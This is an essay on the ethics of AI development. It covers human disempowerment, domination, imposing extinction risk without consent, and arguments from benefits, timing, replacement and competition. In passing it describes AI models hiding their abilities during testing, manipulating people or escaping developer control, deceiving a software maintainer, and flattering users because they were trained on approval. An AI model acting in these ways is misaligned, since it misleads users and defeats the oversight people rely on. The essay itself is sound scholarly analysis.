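Nobody has yet measured this kind of loss, but in *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a more personal kind in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper counts a person as disempowered in a particular situation to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. If an AI drafts her letter about a plan to clear a forest and the letter doesn't express what she thinks, she has lost some power over that decision, even though she could have written it herself.

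The study used an automated tool to rate how far each conversation risked having such effects. The most common severe risk, that a conversation would distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. The risks were more common when people talked about relationships and other personal matters. Some users sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them, and a few regretted it afterwards. One said "it wasn't me". Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, the riskier ones got more approval than average. The proportion of risky conversations in that group seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers don't know why.

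The assistant was working for these users, not against them, and many of them liked what it did. Any complaint they have is against a developer that trains its models partly on what users like at the time, since that may reward a model for telling people what they want to hear. The findings are little evidence of whether people are losing control of the economy or the state, but Sharma and colleagues suggest how the two could be connected. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the people in those teams let the AI decide what matters, a growing share of important work will reflect values that nobody chose.

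*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI leave out politics. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, every feedback loop makes things worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička thinks this treats technology as if it developed by its own logic. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Widespread fear of losing control to AI could likewise start a movement against it long before that happened, and change the course of events.

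Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people noticed and resisted, companies would use their growing wealth to shape politics against them. Jedlička is right that this may not work, especially early on, when companies still need workers and politicians still need votes. But if Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds, resistance also gets harder the longer people wait, because strikes and boycotts depend on the leverage that AI reduces. Jedlička doesn't expect a peaceful outcome either. He thinks people's expectations about AI could themselves cause major social conflict, so if he is right, a smooth decline is less likely but the future doesn't look much safer.

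### What it means to lose power

The philosopher Bales (2024) argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that people who worry about losing power may be worried about quite different things. He writes about AI systems that seize power for themselves, but his distinctions are also useful where companies or governments control the systems.

People can lose the power to live a good life, for example because they can no longer get food and shelter, form friendships or do things they find meaningful. Bales calls this incapacitation. Humanity can also lose its influence over how civilisation develops, which he calls disenfranchisement. And people can become subject to someone who can get them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. This isn't always bad. A basketball coach has power over the players, but they have agreed to it and it benefits them. Bales calls this kind of power domination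 only when it is illegitimate.

A pensioner in the rich economy that Kulveit and colleagues imagine might have a comfortable life and good friends. She wouldn't be incapacitated, but humanity would have little influence left. If instead one man commanded an army of perfectly obedient AI systems, he would dominate everyone else, but humanity wouldn't be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human being would still decide what happens. Everyone except that man would have lost their say as completely as if AI systems had taken over.

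The supplier's bad deal doesn't amount to any of these losses, because she still runs her business and can sell to someone else. Her position would be different if three manufacturers bought nearly everything that firms like hers produce, and their agents could drop her whenever they liked. She might then accept bad terms without being asked, to keep their favor.

Bales concludes that powerful AI systems could disempower people in several ways. He argues that the most radical forms would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably. The chance of such a catastrophe is a separate question from whether people would have a complaint if a powerful AI system treated them well.

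### Power that nobody uses

Republicans in political philosophy (unrelated to the American party) think they would. Philip Pettit, who did most to revive this tradition, argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that freedom means not being subject to anyone's power to interfere at will. His standard example is a slave whose kind master never beats him and lets him do as he likes. But the master could change his mind tomorrow, so the slave has to watch the master's moods and keep him happy. Pettit holds that the slave is unfree even if the master never interferes.

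If he is right, people could have a complaint against a developer even before anyone has lost a sale or an argument to its AI. Suppose a company builds a system that can outbargain, outpersuade and outmanoeuvre everybody else, and no one can hold the company accountable for how it uses the system. Other people would then depend on the company's goodwill. Paying them wouldn't end that dependence, because they would still be under the company's power. People who had lost their wages to AI and lived on whatever its owners chose to give them would be dependent in the same way. Bales cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that we should want to avoid being under the power of AI systems even if they never exercise it.

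One might object that this makes domination too common. A strong man could rob most of the people he passes in the street, and nobody thinks he wrongs them by going to the gym. Republicans reply that he can't rob them at will, because the police would probably arrest him. They object only to power that nobody can check. A government is stronger than any citizen, but it needn't dominate its citizens if courts, elections and a free press force it to take account of their interests.

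By that reply, a system may outperform everyone without putting them at the company's mercy if the company must let outsiders inspect it, courts can make the company pay for the damage it does, and customers can easily leave. Such accountability requires knowing which system did what, and for whom. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose that AI agents act through "algorithmic corporations", which people would own but AIs would run. Such a corporation could hold property and be sued, and each of its official acts would need a secure digital certificate so that anyone could trace the act to a human owner.

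This would help the supplier, who would know whom to sue if an agent cheated her in a contract. It would help the software maintainer less, because an agent doesn't need a certificate to open a fake account, and one that meant to deceive people wouldn't offer to show one.

Checks also have to be strong enough to restrain what they check. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could closely supervise AI systems that do most of the economy's work, because the systems would do too much, too fast. A company whose system can outargue regulators and win over voters might also weaken the institutions that hold it to account. So accountability seems a good answer for systems that somewhat outmatch people, but a much less certain one for systems that also outmatch courts and parliaments.

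Others think that if engineers could make a system that reliably respected people's interests, it might not matter that nobody could overpower it. Bales allows that a group of AI systems might set up institutions of their own to prevent any of them from abusing people. In *Liberty and Domination* (2008), the philosopher Matthew Kramer imagines a giant who could easily subjugate his neighbours but wants only to live by himself. Kramer thinks their freedom depends on how likely the giant is to interfere with them, so if he almost certainly never will, they are hardly less free than if he didn't exist.

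Kramer seems right that the giant doesn't wrong his neighbours just by growing up. But a company decides what an AI system should care about, often imperfectly, as the attack on the maintainer showed, and can usually retrain it later. Even if the system never wanted to interfere with anyone, people would still depend on whoever could change what it wanted. To meet the republican objection, a developer would therefore have to put decisions about what the system wants under other people's control too.

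## Imposing risks on people who have not agreed

Republicans object to power over other people even if nobody ever uses it, and one can object similarly to risks that come to nothing. Suppose an engineer lets a heavy lorry cross a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing under it, and the bridge holds. The driver would have good reason to be angry if he found out. Yet if an act is right whenever it turns out well, the engineer did nothing wrong. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, uses a case like this to show how far that view departs from what most people think.

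Developers may be doing something similar on a much larger scale. Some of the risks they create are ordinary, such as a translator losing her living. But a system that outperformed everyone strategically might escape its developer's control, and then kill people or leave them with no say in what happens. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10 to 25%. Even on that estimate, such a catastrophe will probably never happen.

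### Why some risks need no permission

People have a right not to be killed, but if they also had a right not to be put at risk of death, they could forbid ordinary activities. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that somebody there will die. If every resident could forbid this, nobody could drive. Hansson adds that neighbours could also stop each other from heating their houses with coal.

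An obvious remedy is to limit the right to risks above some threshold, perhaps one in 100,000. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Nozick pointed out that traditional theories of rights count even the theft of a pin as a violation. A theory that sets no minimum size for a harm has no obvious way to set a minimum probability.

Hansson accepts a right against risk but allows other considerations to override it. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) instead distinguishes how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. When a careful driver in a well-maintained car kills someone, something out of the ordinary has usually gone wrong. Häggström thinks a very capable AI system may well develop goals that conflict with ours unless its developers manage to prevent it. If he is right, an AI disaster might not be abnormal in this way, and comparing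 AI development with careful driving would be misleading even if the two risks were equally probable.

### One gamble, several tests

Suppose a new AI system has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Otherwise, it cures diseases that would have killed 200 million people early. Nobody knows the real figures, but these make it easier to compare the tests philosophers have proposed.

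The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. On average, the system would save 198 million lives and kill 80 million people, a net gain of 118 million lives. The developer may go ahead if the only alternative is never to build it. But suppose ten years of safety research would cut the risk to 0.1%, and 50 million of the 200 million patients would die in the meantime. Waiting would then save about 150 million lives on average and kill 8 million people, a net gain of 142 million lives, so the developer ought to wait.

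The result also depends on whether one counts people who would never be born. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10 million billion people could still live on Earth, and one per cent of that is 100 trillion. Curing the living could not make up for such a loss, though the system might if it also protected humanity from other causes of extinction.

The usual argument for expected value is that it gives the best results in the long run. Hansson notes that if a region can expect 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, the law will almost certainly save about 100 lives a year, because luck evens out over many accidents. Luck can't even out in the same way for human extinction, because it could happen only once.

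Expected value also ignores who bears the risk. In another of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. A repairman sent to fix the leak would have a 90% chance of dying, while releasing the gas would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected-value test favours sending the repairman, since 0.9 expected deaths are fewer than 10, but a manager who refused to send him would not seem irrational. In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson (2000) contrasts mainstream economists, who are reluctant to say that a poor person's gain outweighs a rich person's loss, with risk analysts, who let a rich person's gain justify exposing a poor person to danger.

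One could instead require that each person expect to gain. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of death reduces life expectancy by about five months. If the system's treatments would otherwise give her two extra years, she should welcome the gamble. Someone who could never get the treatments has no reason to welcome it. Some of the world's 8 billion people would surely expect to lose, so this requirement would almost certainly rule out the system. But it would also rule out driving, since a stranger's trip to work usually doesn't benefit the people it endangers.

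Hansson proposes judging a whole practice of taking risks. For example, you and I may expose each other to the risks of driving because we both gain from being allowed to drive. The exchange can be indirect, as when someone who lives beside one factory buys goods from another that endangers other people. But everyone could still gain in a society that protected one class and left the dangerous jobs to another, whose members were only slightly better off than they would be outside society. To rule this out, Hansson requires that any risk be "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

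In the AI example, everyone bears the same risk, because the developer's owners would die along with everyone else, but the benefits might be unequal. If a few companies kept most of the profits and poor countries waited decades for the cures, the gamble would fail Hansson's test. It might pass if everyone got a fair share. Hansson sets no upper limit on the risk as long as each person still benefits on balance, so someone who thinks no company should take a 1% risk of killing everyone, however fairly it shares the benefits, needs a different argument.

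### Prospects and outcomes

The contractualist philosopher T. M. Scanlon held that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On his view, we decide what people could reasonably reject by comparing their objections one at a time, without adding them up, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death. Contractualists disagree about whether to compare people's prospects beforehand or their eventual outcomes when nobody knows who will suffer.

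*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains the disagreement with a case from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. If full health is worth 10, death 0 and life with a paralysed leg 8, the risky vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child, and Frick would choose it. Someone who looks at outcomes would choose the first vaccine, because about 1,000 children would die under the risky one, and each of them has a stronger objection than any child with a paralysed leg.

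If we judge the 1% gamble by each person's prospects, it can be easy to justify. Each of the 8 billion people can object to a 1% chance of death. But a dying patient whom the system would cure has a much stronger objection to not building it, because the patient would lose a 99% chance of life. Since this approach compares individual objections without adding them up, one such patient would be enough to justify putting everyone at risk.

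Some contractualists avoid this by adding up weaker objections if they are strong enough to be relevant. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) counts an objection to a smaller burden as relevant if a person could refuse to bear that burden to spare someone else the larger one. In Curran's example, Harry must cross a road to save a choking child, despite a tiny chance that a car will kill him. It is much less clear that he would have to accept a 1% chance of death. If he could refuse, then 8 billion objections to a 1% risk could together outweigh one patient's objection, though perhaps not the objections of 200 million patients.

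Rüger also objects to judging by prospects. A villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of them weak. He will either shoot at the weak box, killing Zeta inside, or shoot at the other 25, injuring their occupants and reducing each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. Contractualists would save Zeta. Now suppose that the boxes are opaque, so nobody knows who is in the weak one. Each hostage's expected well-being is then slightly higher if the villain shoots at the weak box (about 9.62) than if he shoots at the others (about 9.52). Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make it right to let someone die. Judging by prospects would also make it easier for a developer to justify ruining a few workers if nobody knew in advance which ones.

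Judging risks by their outcomes might seem the stricter approach. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from an aircraft. Each of the ten million people in his position had only a one-in-a-million chance of injury, but somebody was almost certain to be hurt. On this approach, the victim could reject air travel altogether unless they received full compensation, which Endörfer supposes would cost $500,000.

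Oddly, under the same approach, a risk of extinction may be easier to justify than separate risks to each person. If everyone faces a separate 1% risk of death, about 80 million people will almost certainly die, and each will have an objection as strong as any patient's. But if the system kills either everyone or no one, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies. Curran argues that we should then discount each person's objection by the improbability of the catastrophe, which makes it as weak as it was when judged by prospects. Curran is writing about how much to spend on preventing catastrophes, but the reasoning seems to apply to causing them too.

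Curran thinks the difference makes sense, because expected deaths matter only as a guide to what we can reasonably expect to happen. But it is hard to see why a risk should be easier to justify when everyone survives or dies together. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people live under, which would give people an objection to the gamble even if they survived it.

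Compensation helps to justify the risks of flying, but it can't do the same for the risk that AI leads to human extinction or loss of control. A company can pay a worker displaced by AI, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay. If people survived but lost control, any compensation would depend on whoever had taken control.

### The taxi at the bridge

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it begins to open and asks his passengers whether he should jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing them all, so they would say no. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which was about to release GPT-5 in August 2025. The potential benefit was far greater than five minutes saved, but 8 billion lives were at stake rather than four, and nobody could reliably estimate the risk. Unlike the driver, Altman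 had not asked the people he was putting at risk. Häggström concludes that Altman had an even stronger duty to hold back.

OpenAI released GPT-5, and the catastrophe did not happen. This is some evidence that the risk was small, but it doesn't settle whether the company acted rightly. Häggström compares the decision to the first atomic test, in July 1945. Physicists thought it very unlikely that the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, which we now know was impossible, but they still had some doubt when the test went ahead.

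Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström takes that figure seriously but doesn't base his whole argument on it, because philosophers still disagree about how to weigh tiny chances of enormous losses. He thinks developers should have to show before release that the risk is small, and that they have failed to do so. No set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, and a capable model may hide its abilities during testing.

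The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction that someone would accept from AI development. His own is 2%. Häggström warns against accepting that risk for each new model, since after a few dozen releases humanity would be more likely extinct than alive. If the risks were independent, this would take 35 releases. They may not be, because several safe releases are evidence that the next model is safe, though weaker evidence if that model is much more capable.

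Aaronson accepts a 2% risk because humanity faces other dangers that AI might help to avert. Suppose humanity has a 5% chance of extinction this century without advanced AI. If AI halved that risk but added 2% of its own, the total risk would fall to about 4.5%. If it added 10%, the low end of Amodei's range, the total would rise to about 12.5%. So this argument works only if AI is much less dangerous than Amodei has suggested, or the other dangers are much worse than in this example.

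Refusing AI would also leave people to die of diseases it might have cured, or to live in poverty it might have ended. Decker takes this reply furthest in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that everyone will die anyway, so extinction would only change the timing of those deaths, and that AI is the only plausible way to prevent them. He thinks most people would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality.

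They might, but immortality is only a possibility, and it matters when people die. A ten-year-old who dies in a catastrophe may lose seventy years of life. The fact that she would have died eventually no more excuses her death than it would excuse murder. Decker also compares developing AI at substantial risk only with stopping it altogether, but developers could go more slowly, or build systems that can design drugs but can't outmanoeuvre people.

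Many people also think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. On that view, a person killed by an AI system has a stronger complaint than a patient who dies because nobody built the system. But the distinction is less helpful when there are very many patients and the risk is very small.

Decker also argues that opponents of AI can't object to risk as such, since they impose risks on others by driving to work, and that once they argue about probabilities they have accepted consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter. Hansson's test suggests that someone can accept some risks and reject others without being a consequentialist. It allows driving because the people endangered share fairly in the benefits, and it could forbid a practice with greater total benefits if the people endangered did not share fairly in them.

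### What could count as consent

A patient can refuse an operation, but no one can opt out of a risk that AI poses to the whole world. If everyone had a veto, one refusal could stop an AI project. Otherwise, some people would face the risk without having agreed to it. Häggström concludes that the medical standard of informed consent doesn't suit projects on this scale, but he still thinks AI companies need democratic consent from the population as a whole.

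More than a billion people use AI. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter perhaps accepts that the letter may contain mistakes, but this is weak evidence that they accept the risk of a system escaping its developer's control, because giving up chatbots wouldn't protect anyone from that. Users also don't consent for other people, just as a passenger who accepts some risk of a plane crash doesn't accept it for a farmer under the flight path.

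Elections are a more promising way to obtain consent, because governments often accept risks on behalf of their citizens, for example when they license nuclear power stations. Häggström thinks that democratic consent to advanced AI would require well-informed voters and election campaigns focused on its risks. That may be too demanding, since few policies get such attention. But even a weaker standard would require elected representatives to consider the risk and decide to accept it. American representatives also have no authority to accept it for the roughly 95% of people who live in other countries.

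Sam Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a governance board. The company never did so, according to *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a Truthdig opinion piece that accuses AI companies of acting without the public's permission.

Polls in the United States suggest that the public would not readily give that permission. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, from October 2026, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, reported by Our World in Data in November, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

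These answers make it hard to claim that the public has silently agreed. They aren't a decision against AI either, because people can worry about a risk and still think it worth taking. Poll respondents also give their opinions without becoming responsible for the result. Even if 64% had favoured taking the risk, everyone else would still have been exposed to it.

### Calls for a ban, a pause or a licence

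In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build such AI safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 32,000 people soon signed, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. In the institute's own polling, 64% agreed with the position and 5% preferred the status quo.

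Scientists can judge how large a risk is, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to accept it for everyone else, so there is good reason to require both conditions. But neither condition covers how the benefits are shared. A system could meet both and still fail Hansson's test if a minority bore the risk and received almost none of the benefits.

The technology policy writer Dean Ball objected that a ban "until proven safe" might prevent the research needed to prove it. He also feared that enforcing the ban worldwide would require a global body with dangerous powers. The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, replied that people were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". His reply is a good defence of a short statement, but it doesn't address the worry about enforcement, which matters because an unaccountable global regulator could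 dominate people just as a company could.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from December 2026, describes three major proposals in Congress, none of them law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to licensing, since it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

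Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law either. According to a November article in *Reason*, Casar's priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

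A licence would at least make a public authority responsible for accepting the risk. But approval before release may come too late because, as Häggström points out, a company's staff have to use a model to test it. If a system could manipulate people or escape during testing, a regulator would need to step in while the company was still developing it.

A lasting ban would need strong public support. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, the philosophers Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that rapid job losses could unite workers behind one. They even consider backing faster automation in the short run, so that workers feel enough pain to organise, though they admit that this is ethically dubious and might be self-defeating if the public found out. Campaigners who did this would themselves be exposing people to ruin without their consent.

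## Whether benefits or rivals justify going ahead

A developer can admit that some people will lose their livelihoods to its systems and that others will be exposed to risk, and still think it is permissible to build them. It might argue that other people's gains outweigh these losses, or that a rival would build much the same system anyway.

### When the winners could pay but don't

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Hardly any new technology passes that test. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test, which a change passes if the winners gain enough that they could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do so. The entrant's lower price in the earlier example was a Kaldor-Hicks improvement because the buyers gained more than the sellers lost, but it was not a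 Pareto improvement because the buyers paid the sellers no compensation.

Kaldor wanted economists to be able to recommend free trade in grain without weighing a landlord's disappointment against a labourer's cheaper bread. He thought that whether to compensate the landlords was a political question. That may suit an economist, but it doesn't answer the translator's complaint. If she has lost $15,000 a year, and the winners could make that up and still be ahead, her loss was avoidable, which seems to strengthen her complaint.

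Hicks had a better reply. He expected that if a society kept making changes that passed the test, different people would lose each time and nearly everybody would gain in the long run. The translator loses work to machine translation but gains when AI makes legal advice cheaper. This is a fair answer to someone with many years ahead of her, but a poor one to a 58-year-old who won't find work again. It also fails if the same people lose every time, as people who live on wages might if AI kept taking over new kinds of work.

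Utilitarians choose whatever produces the most total welfare, counting a dollar for more when it goes to somebody poor. Their case for AI can be strong, and it doesn't depend on hypothetical compensation. A model that costs a few thousand translators part of their income may let millions of people read a contract or a hospital letter. Utilitarians would want the translators compensated if that raised total welfare further, but they would build the model even if nobody paid, as long as no better option was available.

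Rawls objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, and she is the one who benefits. When the translator is harmed and a stranger benefits, nothing in the translator's own life makes up for her loss.

This objection can't rule out every trade-off, or one person made worse off could block a vaccine. Much depends on what the winners gain. A patient who would otherwise misread the dose on a prescription has a stronger claim than a translator who must change jobs, even if we compare only those two people. A million readers who each save a dollar on a thriller have very small claims, and it is doubtful that any number of such claims should outweigh a lost livelihood. A general-purpose model serves both the patient and the readers, so the patient's need may justify building it without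 justifying every use a deployer makes of it.

### The timing of superintelligence

The largest benefit anyone promises living people is a much longer life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when it would be best to launch a superintelligent system, counting only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

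Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. After a successful launch, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everybody, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If the treatments added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

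That compares launching now with never launching. If safety research steadily reduces the risk, it can be better to wait, although people go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the best date amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to

x* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the time to launch is when the risk reaches about 19%. Starting from 50%, that takes a little over nine years. If research removes only 1% a year, the threshold rises to 69%. One should then launch at once and accept the 50% risk, because waiting would achieve so little.

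Bostrom adds that people who care less about distant years, or who dislike gambling with their lives, should wait longer, while the prospect of a better life as well as a longer one usually favours haste. He also expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. That favours a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full use.

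These averages combine people whose interests conflict. If research removed 10% of the risk each year, then under the same formula someone who expects to live five more years would launch at a risk of 65%, while a child who expects to live seventy more would wait until the risk fell to 11%. Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ in this way. He thinks giving priority to the worst off strengthens the case for speed, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and some of them would die before a later launch.

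Rawls's objection is especially serious here. Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the expected share of people who die. A launch could then be certain to kill four billion people and give the other four billion 1,400 years each. The simple model would count this as a gain because the average would rise from 40 years to 700, even though the survivors' extra years would not benefit the people killed.

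Bostrom leaves future generations out of his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and says that the analysis doesn't support any policy on its own. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic still expected people to quote it as a general argument for speed. The reply was that its narrow viewpoint might be one part of a more complicated ethics. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Even if Bostrom is right, his argument covers only systems that would greatly extend people's lives or speed up the development of others that will, so it can't justify putting people out of work with a system that only answers customers' calls more cheaply.

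### Replacing people with something better

AI systems might themselves also benefit. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, assumes that people will one day be able to create artificial minds that are conscious, can love and write novels, and lack human failings such as cruelty and physical decline. Such beings could live much better lives than people, and perhaps use fewer resources. Shiller concludes that humanity should then arrange its own extinction to make room for them.

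Shiller's argument depends on a comparison with climate change. Most people think it wrong to enrich ourselves slightly by leaving later generations a ruined planet. That remains wrong even though a different policy would lead to different people being born, so nobody in the ruined world would have been better off under it. Shiller argues that if we must not make the future much worse for a small gain, we should also make it much better when that takes only a small sacrifice, whoever then comes to exist.

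He says nobody may force this change on people who don't want it, and nobody would have to die early. People would have fewer children, or none, though those who wanted children could still have them. The last humans would have their artificial successors for company. He leaves open whether replacing humanity is a duty or only "the good and decent thing", and he accepts that sceptics may take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

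Others have taken up a similar idea with fewer reservations. In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Faggella compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and asked whether AI might carry it further. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. A researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that it would be all right if humans didn't survive, because AI has learned from human writing, so the human spirit would live on.

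One can resist the first step of Shiller's comparison, because people on a ruined planet will be there to suffer, while artificial beings who are never created won't be there to miss anything. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) defends what Torres calls an equivalence view, which fits this reply. On this view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. Humanity's end would be no tragedy if everybody freely chose not to have children, but if AI killed eight billion people, it would be the worst catastrophe possible, and what came afterwards would not make it better or worse. We would then have no duty to make way for happier beings, though we would still be free to do so. However, it also becomes harder to explain what is wrong with the climate policy if life on the ruined planet is still worth living.

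Torres also warns that people who agree that humanity must survive may mean different things by "humanity". Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count non-biological descendants as human if they have at least comparable moral status. By such definitions, AI could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction. A company that promises to protect humanity's future should therefore say whether it means the future of our species.

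Another reply is that being partial to people is justified. A mother doesn't have to give up her son for a kinder, cleverer boy. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whom Torres quotes, argues that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last, so someone who values human friendship or music has a reason to want them to continue rather than be replaced by something equally good. The English philosopher Bernard Williams imagined benevolent aliens who come to manage human affairs, and thought people could fairly ask anyone who supported the aliens, "Which side are you on?" The Vox article argues that value is always value to someone, and people are valuable to themselves. But it also criticises humanists who treat human nature as fixed, since people have always changed themselves.

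Shiller thinks that attachment to one's species is a bias like attachment to one's race or sex. But unlike a racist, somebody who wants humanity to continue need not deny the claims of any existing being. The comparison would be closer if conscious AI systems already existed and people refused them the means to live.

If such systems would matter morally, so would the way developers make them. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, a simulated human brain built from scans of thousands of volunteers. Her makers adjust her through the equivalent of millions of years of brain activity, much of it in a state like a dream or psychosis, then secretly test her in virtual settings. Confining, deceiving and rewriting a person in this way would seem deeply wrong. Bradley and Saad think it may be possible to make such beings safe without mistreating them,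 but they argue that developers should delay until they know how. A developer who cares about the good of its successors therefore has a strong reason to wait.

Because of the limits Shiller sets, the argument also doesn't justify much of what developers do now, such as ruining translators' livelihoods or risking everyone's lives. Under those limits, living people should have to make only a comparatively small sacrifice, and no one may impose the change on them.

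### If one developer stops, another will build it

Developers who make no claims about the distant future can still argue that their competitors will build the AI anyway. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that the same excuse would cover almost anything, even contract killing, since someone else will always be willing to do it. Yet people who judge acts by their consequences find the excuse hard to refute.

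Glover distinguishes this excuse from the claim that one's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each instead takes one bean from each of the villagers' hundred bowls, which hold a hundred beans apiece. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, if a hundred AI companies each took 1% of a translator's work, each would have done her some harm.

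The scientist claims instead that his refusal would change nothing because another person would step in. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on the paper, explains that for Glover an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. But Glover thinks people often overlook the side effects of refusing. The scientist could do something useful instead. His refusal might make colleagues think less of weapons research, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Small effects can also build on each other, as when more people desert a party because its vote is falling. Glover admits that side effects don't settle every case. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects might have little reason of this kind to refuse.

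Under the counterfactual test of harm, the excuse that a rival would have gone ahead anyway depends on what the rival would have done and when. If a rival would have taken all the translator's clients on the same day, the developer left her no worse off. If the rival was six months behind and she was earning $40,000 a year, the developer cost her up to $20,000. So a developer who relies on this excuse needs evidence of how soon a rival would have released a comparable system, and how good it would have been.

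Anthropic makes the stronger claim that its participation improves the outcome. Bradley and Saad quote its statement that it pursues its mission "by building frontier systems". In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic calls this a calculated bet. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the field to others. It also accepts that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously.

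This is a lesser-evil argument, and it can be sound. But anyone making it has to compare the world with the careful company to the world without it, not just the company to its rival. Suppose that, left alone, the rival would launch in ten years with a 6% risk of disaster. If the careful company enters, the two race, and one of them launches in five years, when the company's system would carry a 5% risk and the rival's 10%. If each is equally likely to launch first, the overall risk is 7.5%, so the company's entry has made disaster more likely even though its own system carries half the risk of its rival's. The company would need at least an 80% chance of launching first to avoid raising the risk.

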